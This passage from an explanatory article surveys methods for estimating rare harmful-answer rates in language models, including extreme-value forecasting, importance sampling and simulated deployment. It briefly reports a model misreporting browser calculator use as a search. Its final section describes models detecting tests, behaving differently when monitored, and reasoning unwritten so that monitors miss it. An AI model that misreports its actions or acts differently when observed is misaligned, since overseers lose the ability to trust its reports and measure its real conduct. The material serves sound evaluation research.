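A few wordings can account for most of the average rate of harmful answers. If users chose evenly among the 26 versions of the request about xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully at least 1% of the time, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A test with one wording per request could easily miss nearly all of these harmful answers.

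Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict how bad the worst of a set of new prompts would be. If G(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher rate is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The formula assumes that the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the tested ones. Angell and colleagues took G from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites, and their predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%.

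This was an easy test, because the random split would have put rewrites of practically every request in both parts. It shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't show whether the method can do so for new requests. G also came from only about 2,300 prompts, so it contains no information about prompts worse than all of those.

### Extrapolating to worse prompts

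Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how often a model will fail on prompts that are worse than any they tested. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each tested prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
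4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the line is straight.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10⁸ answers and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts has halved the exponent, and the method predicts that each further tenfold increase will halve it again. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then fail once in 100 answers, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. If the worst of 1,000 had instead failed once in 10⁵ answers, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 90. Since the line depends on only ten prompts, chance differences like this can change the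 forecast substantially.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the normal fit did so in 72%.

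To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which may be a poor guide to the probability of harmful instructions in general. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku drew 100 to 500 answers per request and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but failures common enough to appear in so few answers are also easier to forecast. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead of measuring the probability of a fixed sentence.

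Users experience the average failure rate across prompts, which can be much lower than the worst prompt's rate. In the example with 1% risky prompts, the worst prompt fails once in 100 answers, while the average rate is 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n prompts with one answer each, which is more closely related to the average. For rare failures, this chance is about 1 − e^(−nF), where F is the average failure rate, so a 63% chance among 10,000 prompts implies a rate of about 1 in 10,000. When made from 1,000 requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

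The method also assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users send, and that the worst tested prompts already follow the trend of the tail. The example violates the second assumption. If a sample of 100 prompts contains no risky ones, every prompt in it fails once in a million answers, so the sample has no trend that could be extrapolated to the risky group.

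### Prompts that a program can generate

If a program generates the prompts, the prompt distribution D is known exactly, and the tester can sample prompts that are likely to cause failures more often, then correct for this with weights. Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate how often random inputs lead to an undesirable output, because inputs that are rare in training can become common after release.

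Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses small models and rare next tokens. The inputs are strings of tokens drawn independently from lists such as English words or hexadecimal characters. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion inputs per model and type of input, then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

One of their importance-sampling methods changes the probability of each input token separately. If p(x) is the original probability of token x at some position, the new one is proportional to

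p(x) × e^(s(x)/T),

where s(x) estimates how much the token raises the model's score for the rare output, and T controls the strength of the change. This misses combinations of tokens that have an effect only together, so a second method changes one token at a time in a chain of complete inputs. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling generally beat methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. That ranking depends partly on the adjustment they applied to the estimates before scoring them.

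Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to readable prompts in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned the names and numbers in nine school maths problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures were concentrated on a few values of these variables. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

The program finds such values by repeating the cross-entropy method ten times, then mixes the result with the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this approach needed 156 times fewer prompts than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

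Most of the gains were much smaller than 156, and a few settings showed none. The 156 was for a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers to the same problem, the gain was only 1.06, because random mistakes then hide the systematic ones. Users who ask once don't get a majority vote, so their failure rate is a different quantity. The published gains also come from the settings that turned out best, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

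The estimates revealed differences between the models that an ordinary test would miss. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 2.5 in 10,000 for gpt-oss-20b, 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 6.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These rates are for names and numbers chosen uniformly at random, not for the problems that pupils type in.

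*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, mentioned earlier, generates its prompts from random numbers. The program draws 200 numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the token embeddings of a second, "surrogate" model. It then applies adaptive splitting to those numbers. One of the two failures the paper studied was an answer of 20,000 tokens or more.

With the same surrogate, the estimated frequency of such answers ranged from 3.4 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate for Claude took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct draws would contain about one failure on average. In four cases checked against direct counts, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval.

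The measured frequency depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 54.5% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.9% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Both numbers may be correct, since they are averages over different sets of prompts. The paper presents them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warns that they aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

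### Reusing real conversations

A developer can avoid inventing a distribution of prompts by using people's conversations with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had the model they were about to release write the next answer. A grader model labelled these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release it labelled real answers in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

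Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured ones. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For some categories, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a test made of prompts that had caused failures before. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%, barely better than chance. This is good evidence that prompts chosen because they caused failures are a poor guide to failure rates in use.

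But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The comparison also can't reveal the grader's mistakes, since the same grader labelled both sets of answers.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product, not from the older prompts. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

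Outside researchers don't have such records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Ranking two models by their WildChat estimates correctly identified the one with the lower failure rate 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

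Even the private data covered only part of real use, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. A sample can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a million. To estimate how often such failures occur, Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, as in a stratified estimate.

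### When the model suspects a test

All these estimates assume that f(A | c) is the same in a test as in use. This is true if c covers the model's entire input, including any instructions, tools and files, because a model has the same output distribution whenever its input and settings are the same. But test prompts often differ from real ones in format or context, and a model that detects the difference may behave better than it otherwise would.

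In the example, suppose risky prompts still fail once in 100 answers in real use, but only once in 10,000 in the test because the model suspects one. The stratified estimate is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000002,

about 50 times too low, even though the groups have the right weights. Reweighting the prompts can't correct this, because the error is in the measured failure rates. If the model never fails while it suspects a test, the estimate is zero whatever weights the tester uses.

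Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test. It correctly identified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests, but also labelled 5% of the real conversations as tests. Its written reasoning explicitly mentioned that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. All the rates for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

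Suspicion doesn't necessarily change behaviour, so these numbers don't measure how far off the failure rates were. But according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models sometimes do behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

The most direct remedy is to make the test look the same as real use, which is hardest for agents that edit files and call other programs. Williams and colleagues used one model to simulate the programs' responses and another to judge which transcript in a pair was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code files and records of past responses. The tested model might still detect clues that this judge missed.

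Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this check may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning unwritten might also recognise a test without mentioning it.
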